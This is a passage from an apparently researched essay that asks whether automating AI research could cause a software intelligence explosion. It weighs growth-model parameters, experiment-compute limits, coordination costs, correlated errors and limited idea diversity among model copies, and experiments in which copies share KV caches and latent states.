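where A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, E is research labor and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows along with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many copies on the same chips. Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β. For this reason modellers concentrate on the ratio λ/β, which they call r, and ask whether it is above 1.

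Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues from past data that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, groups it with the model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both models follow Jones in treating research labor as a single quantity, and models of this kind have no ceiling.

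Modellers often leave λ unspecified because r is much easier to estimate from past growth rates. If research input and software quality have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of quality divided by that of input. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. But a λ of 1 with a β of 1 fits those figures exactly as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.5. Trammell co-wrote the paper, yet its calibration has no ceiling either.

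Chan and colleagues average estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three subfields of AI research, and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Taken literally, this λ means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies research effort by 2.6. It is hard to believe that each researcher becomes more productive as others are added. More likely, the compute available to researchers grew over the same years and produced some of the gains attributed to labor. Chan and colleagues warn that this could bias r upward. Ho and Whitfill also measured labor by counting everyone who had published in a subfield. For two of the three subfields, their 90% range for r includes values below 1. Tadepalli simply assumes that λ is at most 1.

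The value of λ strongly affects how quickly progress accelerates, even when r stays the same. With the average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster after about 17 months, because each doubling of software quality takes 24% less time than the last. If λ is 0.5 and β falls in proportion, each doubling takes only 9% less time, and the same acceleration takes about 44 months.

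Adding a ceiling makes a bigger difference, and how much depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases. Putting a ceiling on E in the equation above, with r at about 1.39 as in Chan and colleagues' averages, gives a rough idea of the numbers:

- If the ceiling at least doubles each time software quality doubles, it keeps up with the number of copies, and the usual result survives.
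- If it rises by more than 65% but less than doubles, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If it rises by 65%, the extra effort just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the growth rate doesn't keep rising.

Growth would slow if the ceiling rose more slowly than this. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling actually rises, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question.

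The number of copies could reach such a ceiling very early. Chan and colleagues estimate, allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, that OpenAI alone has enough chips to do the work of about 20 million researchers once AI matches human experts at today's running costs. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, so research labor would grow several thousandfold before the feedback between software and labor had properly begun, and a company that couldn't usefully employ that many would already be at its ceiling.

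Tadepalli objects to Jones's equation for a different reason. It implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, people do the tasks that AI cannot, and those tasks limit how much any number of copies can add. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. If research needs all of its tasks in fixed proportions, unlimited copies raise output at most tenfold, the same limit that Amdahl's law gives when 10% of the work is sequential. If more of one task can partly make up for less of another, to the degree that Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370-fold. The limit rises when AI learns to do more of the tasks, but copying an AI does not increase the number of tasks it can do.

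### Copies need experiments to run

Tadepalli leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, which may limit copies more than anything else. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a company multiplies its researchers by 1,000 without buying more chips for experiments, each researcher gets a thousandth of the earlier share, or less if the copies run on the same chips.

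This can push the exponent on research labor well below 1 even without any coordination loss. Under the assumptions Cunningham and colleagues use, when a company divides its budget efficiently, a 1% rise in one input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If the same share applied to AI research as a whole, the exponent would be about 0.33, and doubling only the number of researchers would raise research effort by 26%, even if they were perfectly coordinated copies. If ideas are a poor substitute for experiments, the exponent would fall further as the number of copies grew.

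Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports what five current or former employees of leading AI companies expected in a scenario that interviewers described to them in March 2024. In the scenario, a company has 30 AI copies of each employee, with the same skills as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labor. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies have their own chips.

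The researchers thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. The most cautious expected ten years of progress to take four or five years, and the most optimistic expected 60 years of progress in three years. Another expected the early speedup to fade, with three years of progress taking less than four months but ten years of progress still taking three or four years.

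If 900 times as much labor brings 2 to 20 times the progress, the exponent is between about 0.1 and 0.44. This range, like the 0.17 implied by Aschenbrenner's forecast, reflects the shortage of experiments as well as any coordination losses. A single researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has nobody to coordinate with, and would get 30 times as much done if nothing else limited the work. Yet even the most optimistic of the five expected only 20 times the progress from 30 such researchers for every one today. So something besides coordination must be limiting them, and most of the five said it was the time needed to run experiments. One said experiments were already waiting in a queue for compute.

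The copies could use more thought to get more out of each experiment, by catching errors before a run, stopping a failing run early and testing more ideas on small models. The five researchers disagreed about how much this would help. One thought that removing every bug would make experiments 5% faster, while two others thought it would make them two to five times faster. Small experiments are an imperfect substitute for large ones. One researcher pointed out that training a model on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

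One researcher also worried that copies would create more code for one another to review, so that development "slows down the more engineers you add," as in human companies. Another expected large gains from fixing companies' communication and incentive problems, and suggested that workers with the same weights might coordinate in ways that people cannot. But that researcher also guessed that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments, which companies already run despite those problems. If so, better coordination would improve the organization without speeding up research much.

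Forethought interviewed only five people, found through its own contacts, well before AI agents wrote most of the code at leading companies. Newer evidence has not settled whether experiments are the main limit. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and nobody knows whether that will keep working. Existing estimates of how well research labor can replace experiment compute are inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

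### Human supervisors face a worse Brooks's law

As long as people direct the agents, those people have to coordinate with one another. Liang argues that agents make this harder, because everyone produces more and somebody has to fit it all together. He calls this the "AI-era Brooks's law." In his model, n people with agents share a task of size E, and the time they need is

T = cE/n + kn + gτn

The first term is the human work that remains, divided among n people. The second is the usual effort of keeping n people consistent with one another. In the third, τ is the factor by which agents multiply each person's output, and g is the effort of integrating that output.

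With Liang's numbers, the fastest team without AI has 100 people and finishes in 100 units of time. When agents multiply each person's output by ten, the fastest team has 18 people and finishes in 55. If all 100 people stayed on the project and used the same agents, they would need 155, which is longer than they took without AI.

Liang chose these numbers for illustration, and coordination explains only part of the fall from 100 people to 18. Liang also assumes that agents reduce the human work to a tenth, which alone would shrink the best team to 32. The higher integration cost alone would shrink it only to 58. As evidence, Liang cites 2025 data from the software analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers, who wrote more code with AI while their companies delivered software no faster. That fits his model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the extra code was not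 very useful.

Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* models human laboratories and finds that their teams can grow before they shrink. AI makes research cheaper, so a laboratory can do more of it, but AI also takes over tasks that team members used to do. Which effect is stronger depends on how capable the AI is and how much of the field's work it can automate.

Liang's law would matter much less if copies could check and integrate one another's work. The copies would then do the work of integration, and the important question would be whether that work grows faster than the number of copies. Until copies can do this, a company can have a million well-coordinated copies and still wait for a few hundred people to decide what to do with their results.

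### Whether copies could raise the ceiling

The strongest reason to doubt that the ceiling will hold research back for long is that AI researchers could think faster as well as be more numerous. Suppose that in the earlier project, with 5% sequential work, four-fifths of the sequential part is thinking and the rest is waiting for experiments. A thousand copies finish it 19.6 times as fast as one person if they think at human speed, and 88 times as fast if they think 30 times faster. Experiments then take up almost all of the remaining time, and no further increase in speed or numbers can make the project more than 100 times as fast. Liang accepts this and expects that AI could compress a year of sequential insight into days, but only because each copy thinks faster.

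Experiments could also get shorter. Chan and colleagues suggest that laboratories might repeatedly improve one model after its main training run, and that more efficient training would let them reach a given level of ability with less computation. Chan and colleagues do not know how far either method can go.

Merging what copies learn, as Patel imagines, would let a company coordinate many more of them at once, though they would still have to wait for experiments. Copies could also work on better simulators and tools for managing teams. Trammell agrees that research can raise the ceiling, but points out that this research has its own ceiling.

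Davidson, whose work with Eth is among the research Trammell challenges, also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. They cite Trammell and accept that the usual models may fail when research labor becomes extremely large, since some problems have to be solved in sequence. They also note that economists have mainly checked such models against growth of a few percent a year. The equation implies that infinite labor would bring infinite progress in a finite time, which they agree is impossible.

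But an intelligence explosion could matter even if it has a limit. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times faster after software quality has doubled about 8.5 times. That multiplies research labor by about 360, from 20 million researchers to the equivalent of roughly 7 billion. If a company had to use that labor as 7 billion separate copies, Trammell's ceiling would very probably limit the acceleration. The case for a fast acceleration is stronger if much of the growth comes from more capable copies, because a company would have fewer of them to coordinate. Chan and colleagues' equation does not distinguish between more copies and more capable ones, and they say nobody yet knows how to convert gains in ability into an equivalent number of researchers.

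Trammell himself lists ways for AI to speed up research that don't depend on the number of copies. Copies may develop better judgment about which experiments to run, and develop it much faster than people can. Unlike human researchers, they will presumably not leave to start a competitor. Developers might eventually make a group of copies more varied in its thinking than a human team of the same size. Trammell thinks today's copies are much less varied, however, and that this severely limits what they can do together.

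## The view that copies add too little variety

Another objection is that copies think so much alike that the thousandth adds little to what the first few have contributed. This objection applies only to copies, whereas slow experiments would hold up a million different researchers just as much. It combines two claims, that copies have correlated errors, meaning they tend to be wrong on the same questions, and that they have homogeneous ideas, meaning they tend to propose the same few. Either can be true without the other. If a thousand copies all suggest the same good experiment, none of them has made a mistake, but 999 have added nothing. If they suggest a thousand different experiments and then all overrate the same bad one, their errors are correlated even though their ideas are varied.

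### Correlated errors

Suppose n copies each estimate the same quantity, such as how much faster a change would make a training program, and the company uses the average. Each copy's error has a part that all the copies share and a part of its own. The shared part might come from something false the model learned in training, and the rest from differences in context or from random sampling when the model generates text.

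Statisticians measure the typical size of such errors by their variance, which is the average squared error if overestimates and underestimates balance out over many questions. Let one copy's error have a variance of 1, and let r be the portion that comes from the shared part. Averaging leaves the shared portion as it is and divides the remaining 1 − r by n, so the variance of the average is

r + (1 − r)/n

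The average of m independent judges, each as accurate as one copy, has a variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number, which is how many independent judges the group is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is also the correlation between the errors of any two copies (it has nothing to do with the r of the takeoff models). It is 0 if one copy's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if all copies make exactly the same error. At r = 0.2, 1,000 copies are worth about 5 independent judges. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many copies there are:

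| Copies | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The column for r = 0.05 matches the speed-ups that Amdahl's law gave for a project with 5% sequential work because the two formulas are the same. The shared error takes the place of the sequential work, and adding copies doesn't reduce either of them.

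The result predates language models. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same ceiling of 1/r for language models that act as judges, assuming that every pair of judges has the same correlation r. Using different models does not guarantee independence either, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests. For copies of one model, r has to be measured carefully, because accurate copies agree simply by being right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates r separately for the correct and the incorrect answers that a model grades.

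The formula describes averages, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, and it can overstate the value of copies when they vote. Suppose a copy is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of questions, but has a misconception about the other fifth and is right only 30% of the time on those. Overall, it is right 78% of the time. A majority vote of 1,000 copies is almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right 80% of the time. The correlation in this example is about 0.34, so by the formula the 1,000 copies are worth about three independent judges. But a majority vote of three independent judges who were each right 78% of the time would be right 88% of the time.

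All of this concerns pooled answers to a single question. If 1,000 copies each fix a different bug, the company gets 1,000 fixes whatever the correlation. Correlation changes the risk that many tasks fail at once, but not the average number of failures. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of failing at its task. If the failures are independent, about 100 of the 1,000 tasks fail in each batch. If they are perfectly correlated, all 1,000 fail one time in ten, and none fail the rest of the time.

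Even if copies work on separate tasks, they face the same question when one reviews another's work. Suppose the copy that writes some code overlooks 10% of the possible faults, and the reviewer would also overlook 10%. If their errors are independent, 1% of the faults get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, 2.8% do. So even a modest correlation nearly triples the share of faults that both copies miss, although the reviewer still catches most of what the first copy missed.

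### A limited stock of ideas

Homogeneous ideas limit a group in a different way. Suppose a model, given a particular research problem and set of notes, would propose one of 200 ideas, each equally likely, and every copy proposes one independently. With n copies, the expected number of different ideas is 200 × (1 − (199/200)^n), because (199/200)^n is the chance that no copy proposes a given idea. The first ten copies produce almost ten different ideas. A thousand produce about 199, and the next thousand add only about one more, because the model has only 200 ideas to propose.

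Models probably favor some ideas over others, which makes repetition worse. The last column below assumes that half of all proposals go to ten favorites and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining 190:

| Copies | Different ideas, all equally likely | Different ideas, ten favorites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 79 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 186 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 200 |

The parallelization exponent λ for proposing ideas is close to 1 for the first few copies and close to 0 beyond a thousand. But proposing ideas is usually a small part of research. If testing each of the 200 ideas occupies 50 copies for a month, the company can keep 10,000 copies busy. It can also avoid duplicates by having one copy list the ideas and assign them, although this doesn't add any ideas.

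The figure of 200 ideas applies to one problem at one moment. Once the company has tested some of the ideas, the results go into the copies' contexts, and different ideas become likely. Copies of a single model could therefore keep finding new ideas for years, but they would have to wait for each round of results. This makes serial work more important when researchers have similar ideas. A group whose members have different ideas has more to try in each round. For example, two researchers with 200 ideas each, half of them shared, have 300 between them.

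### A company of Avas

"Rebooting the Singularity" (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, assumes by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute. After Kirk-Giannini posted the paper, a commenter debated the value of copies with him. The commenter objected that running two AI systems is not like hiring two people, because the systems are identical clones, whereas people bring their own ideas, training and background. The commenter added that giving ChatGPT twice as much time to think does not make its answers twice as good.

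Kirk-Giannini replied that the second point was about accuracy on a single task, whereas copies of a researcher would work on many tasks at once. On the first point, he accepted the comparison with cloning but drew the opposite conclusion from it. He imagined a company that could either make n copies of Ava, a talented machine learning researcher, or hire n more engineers. The copies would start without any new ideas or training, but he did not expect this to hold them back much, because engineers can retrain and think of new things. If the company hired engineers instead, their average ability would fall as it hired more. He was confident that research effort would grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

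The commenter agreed about the first couple of Avas but expected diminishing returns after that. They argued that a large software company staffed only by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory," with all her biases and blind spots. The commenter thought that science advances more through collaboration and fierce disagreement than through single geniuses, and asked whether five instances of ChatGPT would produce research ideas five times as good as one.

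Five different people probably wouldn't produce ideas five times as good either, so the last question doesn't count against copies in particular. Otherwise, Kirk-Giannini and the commenter were mostly describing different situations. Kirk-Giannini had in mind separate tasks, where the effective number doesn't apply, while the commenter was thinking of ideas and judgments, where either the effective number applies or the stock of ideas runs out.

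How many Avas a company should want depends on the trade-off between talent and variety. Suppose each Ava proposes one good idea from a stock of 200. Other engineers have a good idea only half as often, but never the same one as anybody else. A team of Avas then produces more distinct ideas than an equally large team of other engineers until the teams reach about 320 workers. With 1,000 workers, the Avas have 199 distinct ideas and the others have 500. The example exaggerates how varied people are, since engineers with similar educations often think of the same thing. But it shows how the commenter could be right about a very large company and Kirk-Giannini about a small team.

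Kirk-Giannini's case also depends on the copies becoming different after they start work. Two years of chip design would give a human Ava new habits of thought, but a copy of a current language model would usually gain new context and keep the same weights. The company could retrain some copies on chip design to get more varied researchers, but those copies would no longer share the others' weights and would lose some of the advantages of being copies.

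### Einstein and Bohr

Trammell writes that even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Einstein helped to found quantum theory but never accepted its final form, which Niels Bohr defended against him for decades. A hundred Einsteins could have done many calculations, but they might all have resisted that final form.

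Nobody can test this claim, and Trammell hedges it with "might," but it suggests that copies are likely to be weakest at questioning theories. Copies of a good physicist could share the work of deriving a theory's consequences, which takes many people. But a field also needs somebody to doubt the theory, and a hundred copies are little more likely to do so than one.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue more broadly that intelligence has always come from interaction among different perspectives and that its earlier leaps were social. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let people build on knowledge that no individual had to reconstruct, and writing, law and bureaucracy extended what a society could coordinate. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the economy,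 but the system he worked in was, in their view, more intelligent than he was. They therefore expect more powerful AI to come from societies of agents and people instead of one huge mind.

Their main evidence about AI, however, comes from inside individual models. In earlier work with other colleagues, they found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B simulate a debate in which distinct perspectives question and check one another. Encouraging this debate made the models more accurate. Developers had not trained them to reason this way, and models rewarded only for correct answers began to do it more. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies different roles and subtasks, and recombine the results.

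If one set of weights can produce both sides of a useful argument, copies are less uniform than the clone objection assumes. The paper therefore supports the commenter's view that disagreement matters, but undermines the claim that copies cannot disagree. It does not show how much they can disagree. A simulated critic can catch a mistake in the reasoning, but is less likely to catch a false belief that the model also holds when it plays the critic.

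### Diversity against ability

The best-known theoretical argument for variety is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They used "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it, which need not follow differences in race, gender or age. They reported that a team chosen at random from a large pool of problem solvers typically beat a team of the pool's best, because the best tended to think alike.

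In one of their models, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value representing the quality of a solution. A problem solver is a list of three step sizes, for example 12, 4 and 5. This solver looks 12 points ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 4 points, then 5, and repeats the cycle until no step reaches a higher value. In a team, the next member starts where the last one got stuck. The search ends when every member is stuck at the same point.

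Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, repeated the simulation 1,000 times with teams of nine and values between 1 and 100. Teams of the nine best individuals averaged 92.53, while random teams averaged 94.82 and won 97.6% of the runs. In one example, all nine of the best individuals used the steps 4 and 12, so they got stuck in many of the same places. Nine copies of the single best solver would do worse still, no better than one solver alone, because each copy would take over at a point where its own steps had already failed.

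Hong and Page also presented a theorem in support of the simulation. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) found an error in it and argued that the corrected version is trivial. The corrected theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer alone, that all the solvers together always do, and that several copies of a solver do no better than one. It follows at once that the whole pool beats any number of copies of its best member. The result also requires huge teams drawn from a small set of types. In Thompson's illustration, fifty solvers picked at random from six types will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty out of 10,000 random picks will almost certainly be copies of the same one. She wrote that an employer can't hire that way without an army of clones.

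AI companies can make such an army, which removes one of Thompson's objections to applying the theorem. She also called it artificial to assume that several copies do no better than one, since this rules out an intelligent division of work, and that objection still holds. Ten copies of one algorithm told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, but ten people probably would not. Copies of a language model are more like the people, because a manager can assign each copy a different wall. In the simulation, too, 2,000 copies could each check one point and find the best answer immediately. Real research usually has far too many possibilities to check this way, so it matters where the copies choose to look.

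Thompson doubted that diversity explained the simulation's results at all. She built teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which is how much the solvers' lists of steps differ. These teams did worse than the median random team. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades. A later critique, *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), argues that able solvers can still win a fair comparison even when they are rather alike.

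Grim and colleagues found that the result depends on the problem. On a random landscape, the best solver is just lucky, since its steps usually fail on another landscape. On smoother landscapes, where nearby points have similar values, success on one landscape predicted success on the next, which is closer to what people mean by expertise. Teams of the best solvers then beat random teams. When solvers could choose from a wider range of steps, random teams won again. When all members searched at the same time instead of taking turns, mixed teams of experts and random members did particularly well. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models do not reliably show when.

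These models therefore can't show whether a company should prefer Avas to a mixed group. They do support the narrower claim that when one copy has tried everything it can think of, a second with the same methods and information is unlikely to get further. The results for mixed teams in Grim's study also suggest that a company with many Avas could gain from adding a few weaker colleagues who work differently.

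### When everyone hears the same result

Variety can also disappear because researchers tell each other too much. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives the example of four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works but are unsure about a new one. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get results that count slightly against it. Once all four have heard both results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Now nobody tests the new treatment, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. With the numbers in Zollman's example, this happens 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her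 probability would have been 0.56 and she would have tested the new treatment again.

Zollman then simulated communities of up to about ten researchers. In some, everyone saw everyone's results, while in others the researchers formed a circle and saw only their neighbors' results. The circle was more likely to settle on the better treatment but took longer. He also tried every possible pattern of connections among three to six researchers, and groups with fewer connections were generally slower but more reliable. After a run of bad luck with the better treatment, about four times as many researchers abandoned it in a highly connected group as in a sparse one.

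This effect is fragile. In Zollman's simulations, the better treatment succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the parameters and found that limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and a very small difference between the treatments. On easier problems, limiting communication only slowed the researchers down. A company with thousands of copies testing the same idea would produce so much data that a few unlucky results would hardly matter. The effect is more plausible where each test is a training run so long and expensive that the company can do only a few.

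But copies could fail in Zollman's example even without hearing any results. The four researchers' average probability is just under 0.5, so four copies that all started from this average would prefer the old treatment and never test the new one. The human group at least tries it, because two of its members are more hopeful about it.

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in several kinds of model, including Zollman's and Hong and Page's. Groups find better solutions if their members pursue different ones for a while before agreeing. Sparse networks, slow communication, imperfect copying and reluctance to change one's mind can all prolong this variety. This takes longer, and it helps little when a problem is simple enough to solve by trial and error.

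This is a problem for the firm that Patel imagines, whose AIs merge what they learn and never misunderstand one another. Perfect communication would remove the delays and misunderstandings that allow different approaches to persist. Frequent merging would also make the copies' errors more correlated, because the copies would soon all have the same information. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review that covers networks of AI agents, reports that moderately sparse networks perform best, since agents in very dense ones pass every error on to everyone.

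The company could instead share every result and order some copies to keep testing an option that the rest have given up on. Scientists in Zollman's model choose their own work, so what they test depends on what they believe. Copies would test what their manager assigned, and in Zollman's example a single order to continue would have saved the new treatment. But with thousands of abandoned ideas, the manager has to decide which ones to retry, and a manager that is also a copy may share the blind spots of the copies that abandoned them.

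## Can copies pass what they know to one another directly?

The strong claim about copies depends on whether they can pool what they learn from doing different jobs. Patel expects them to do so partly by exchanging internal states instead of text. Since 2025, several research groups have built small systems that exchange such states.

### Four channels

The narrowest channel is a text message. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each only a few bytes long. The sender writes tokens one at a time and has to choose what to leave out.

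Shared files and logs carry more information, because nobody has to compose them for a particular reader. A company could keep every copy's full transcript, code changes and experiment results in one place and let the other copies search them. But these records are still text, and a copy has to read whatever it finds.

The next channel is a model's internal state. To produce a token, each layer of a model compares the current position with every earlier position in its context, a step called attention. For every position, the layer computes a key, a list of numbers that determines how relevant the position is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information later positions take from it. *DéjàVu* (2024), a paper on running models efficiently, explains that systems store the keys and values in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that the model need not recompute them at every step. This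 cache works as the copy's short-term memory, and one copy can pass it to another with the same weights.

The cache is large. Its size grows in proportion to the context length, the number of layers and the width of the model, according to the formula in *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024). In *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning*, Baquero and Brito (2026) measured a cache of 16.2 megabytes for 141 tokens, which take less than a kilobyte as text. The model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

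An identical copy that reads the same text in the same order computes the same cache, apart from rounding. Sending the cache therefore saves the receiver the work of reading, but despite its size, the cache adds no information to the full transcript. The exception is what researchers call latent thoughts, internal states that a model feeds back into itself without turning them into words, so the transcript does not include them.

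Copies can share the most information through a change to the weights. For the same small model, a full set of weights at two bytes each is 3.4 gigabytes. An update reaches every copy and takes up none of their context.

### Splitting one copy into many

Suppose the notes that introduce a copy to a project run to 100,000 tokens, and the company wants 1,000 copies. The copies would process 100 million tokens if each read the notes separately, but only 100,000 if one read them and the other 999 loaded its cache. After loading the cache, each copy would start its own task from the same point and add only the keys and values for its own new tokens.

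Widely used serving software already does this. *RKSC* (2026) describes how it reuses a cache whenever two requests begin with exactly the same tokens. *Kamera* (Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that processing a 1,024-token piece of video takes about 230 milliseconds, while loading the stored result takes about 5. So the claim that copying removes onboarding relies on ordinary engineering, as long as all the copies begin from identical notes.

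### Joining what separate copies know

After the copies have worked on different tasks, their caches no longer match. Joining them is harder than splitting was, partly because each key also encodes its token's position in the context. Two copies that have each filled positions 1 to 5,000 therefore can't simply pool their caches. *Agent Primitives* (2026) re-encodes the positions so that one agent's cache follows the other's, and uses the same model for every agent so that the caches are compatible. The order of the caches then matters, although parallel reports have no natural order. When Baquero and Brito swapped the order of two caches, accuracy on their main test changed by 1 to 8 points, and by 19 points with another model. Which order was better depended on the model and on whether the senders had seen the question.

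A deeper difficulty is that the joined caches lack links between their contents. Suppose one copy reports that run 14 used the new data loader, and another reports that the new loader skips a tenth of the data. A copy that reads both reports in order can recognize during the second that run 14 is suspect, and its keys and values for the second report then reflect the first. If two copies each read only one report, neither can make that connection, and joining their caches doesn't add it.

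*CacheBlend* (2024) showed that models can give wrong answers for this reason when they reuse separately computed caches, though reuse works when the pieces have little to do with each other. *KVCOMM* (2025) likewise found that the cache for the same text varies substantially with what comes before it. Ma and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy with two-page documents. Accuracy stayed at 57% on questions answerable from one page. On questions that needed both pages, it fell from 41% to 28% with one type of model and from 28% to 15% with another. They studied a single model that reuses stored pages, but two copies' caches would lack the same links.

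Ma and colleagues can repair most of this with a small correction, about 2% of the size of the stored piece. But the model must process both pieces together to compute the correction, and a piece needs a new correction when different content comes before it. The method starts to save computation after about nine uses of the same piece. For a thousand copies whose findings change every hour, most combinations would be new, so the company would have to do the joint processing it wanted to avoid.

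Baquero and Brito tested joining caches on 100 small problems, each split between two agents. One agent might see "1 wog = 7 wibbles" and the other "The race is 49 wibbles," and a third agent had to work out the answer from their caches. An agent solved at most 5% of the problems with either half alone, and all of them with both halves as text. With the joined caches, the third agent solved 96% if the senders had known the question and 86% if they hadn't. On 200 questions that each drew on two real documents, joined caches scored about 7 points below text, and on another set of two-document questions they scored roughly the same as text.

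For two copies, then, joining caches works nearly as well as sending text, but the text is about 10,000 times smaller. Baquero and Brito also report that with more than two agents, joining caches puts the agents' states next to each other but does not by itself combine them. A firm that reabsorbs what thousands of copies have learned would need to combine those states.

### What the experiments with small teams found

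*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, the best-known system for copies of one model. Four agents with the same weights split a question among themselves, either in sequence (planner, critic, refiner and solver) or as three specialists and a summarizer. The agents think in latent thoughts and pass on their caches, and only the last one writes an answer. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects two different models by training a small network to translate one model's cache into a form the other can use.

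| Study | Agents | Tasks | Accuracy against text | Speed against text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 4 | Nine benchmarks in math, science, common sense and code | 2.8% to 4.6% higher | 4 to 4.3 times as fast |
| Fu and colleagues | 2 | Four multiple-choice benchmarks | 3.1% to 5.4% higher | 2.5 times as fast |
| Baquero and Brito | 2 senders, 1 receiver | Two-part problems and two-document questions | Level to 14 points lower | Not compared |

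Translating the cache is faster mostly because the sender doesn't have to write a message. In one of Fu's comparisons, the text version took 1.6 seconds, and the sender spent 1.3 of those writing an 80-token message. Translating the cache took 0.09 seconds.

The gains in accuracy are small and uneven. In Zou's sequential tests with Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, accuracy ranged from 1.6 points lower than with text to 5.4 points higher. Zou and colleagues calculate that latent thoughts could in theory express a line of reasoning 236 to 471 times as efficiently as text, depending on the model, but little of that advantage appeared in the accuracy of the answers.

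The gains also probably do not come from information the agents send each other. Fu and colleagues tested their method with the same model as sender and receiver. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the receiver scored 41.5% after ordinary training on the same data, 46.4% when connected to a copy of itself and 48.0% when connected to a different model. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore appeared when the sender had the same weights and had read the same question, and so had no new information to send.

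Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this more directly by running LatentMAS as usual but giving the receiver the cache from a different question. With Qwen3 models on standard math, science and medical questions, the swap changed scores by less than the 2.8-point advantage over text that Zou had reported for agents in sequence. The receiver needed a well-formed cache, but what the cache was about hardly mattered. On the medical questions, blanking out the cache lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, while a cache about the wrong patient lowered it by 0.4.

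The result was different when only the sender had the facts. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender a list of four invented pairs of names and code words and asked the receiver about one of them. With the right cache, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered every question correctly, compared with 23% to 25% when the cache held an unhelpful list. So one copy can pass facts to another this way. But the same model also answered every question correctly when it had the list as text, and a Mistral model scored only 84% to 86% from the cache, compared with nearly 100% from text. On the evidence so far, exchanging internal states is faster than exchanging text but no more reliable.

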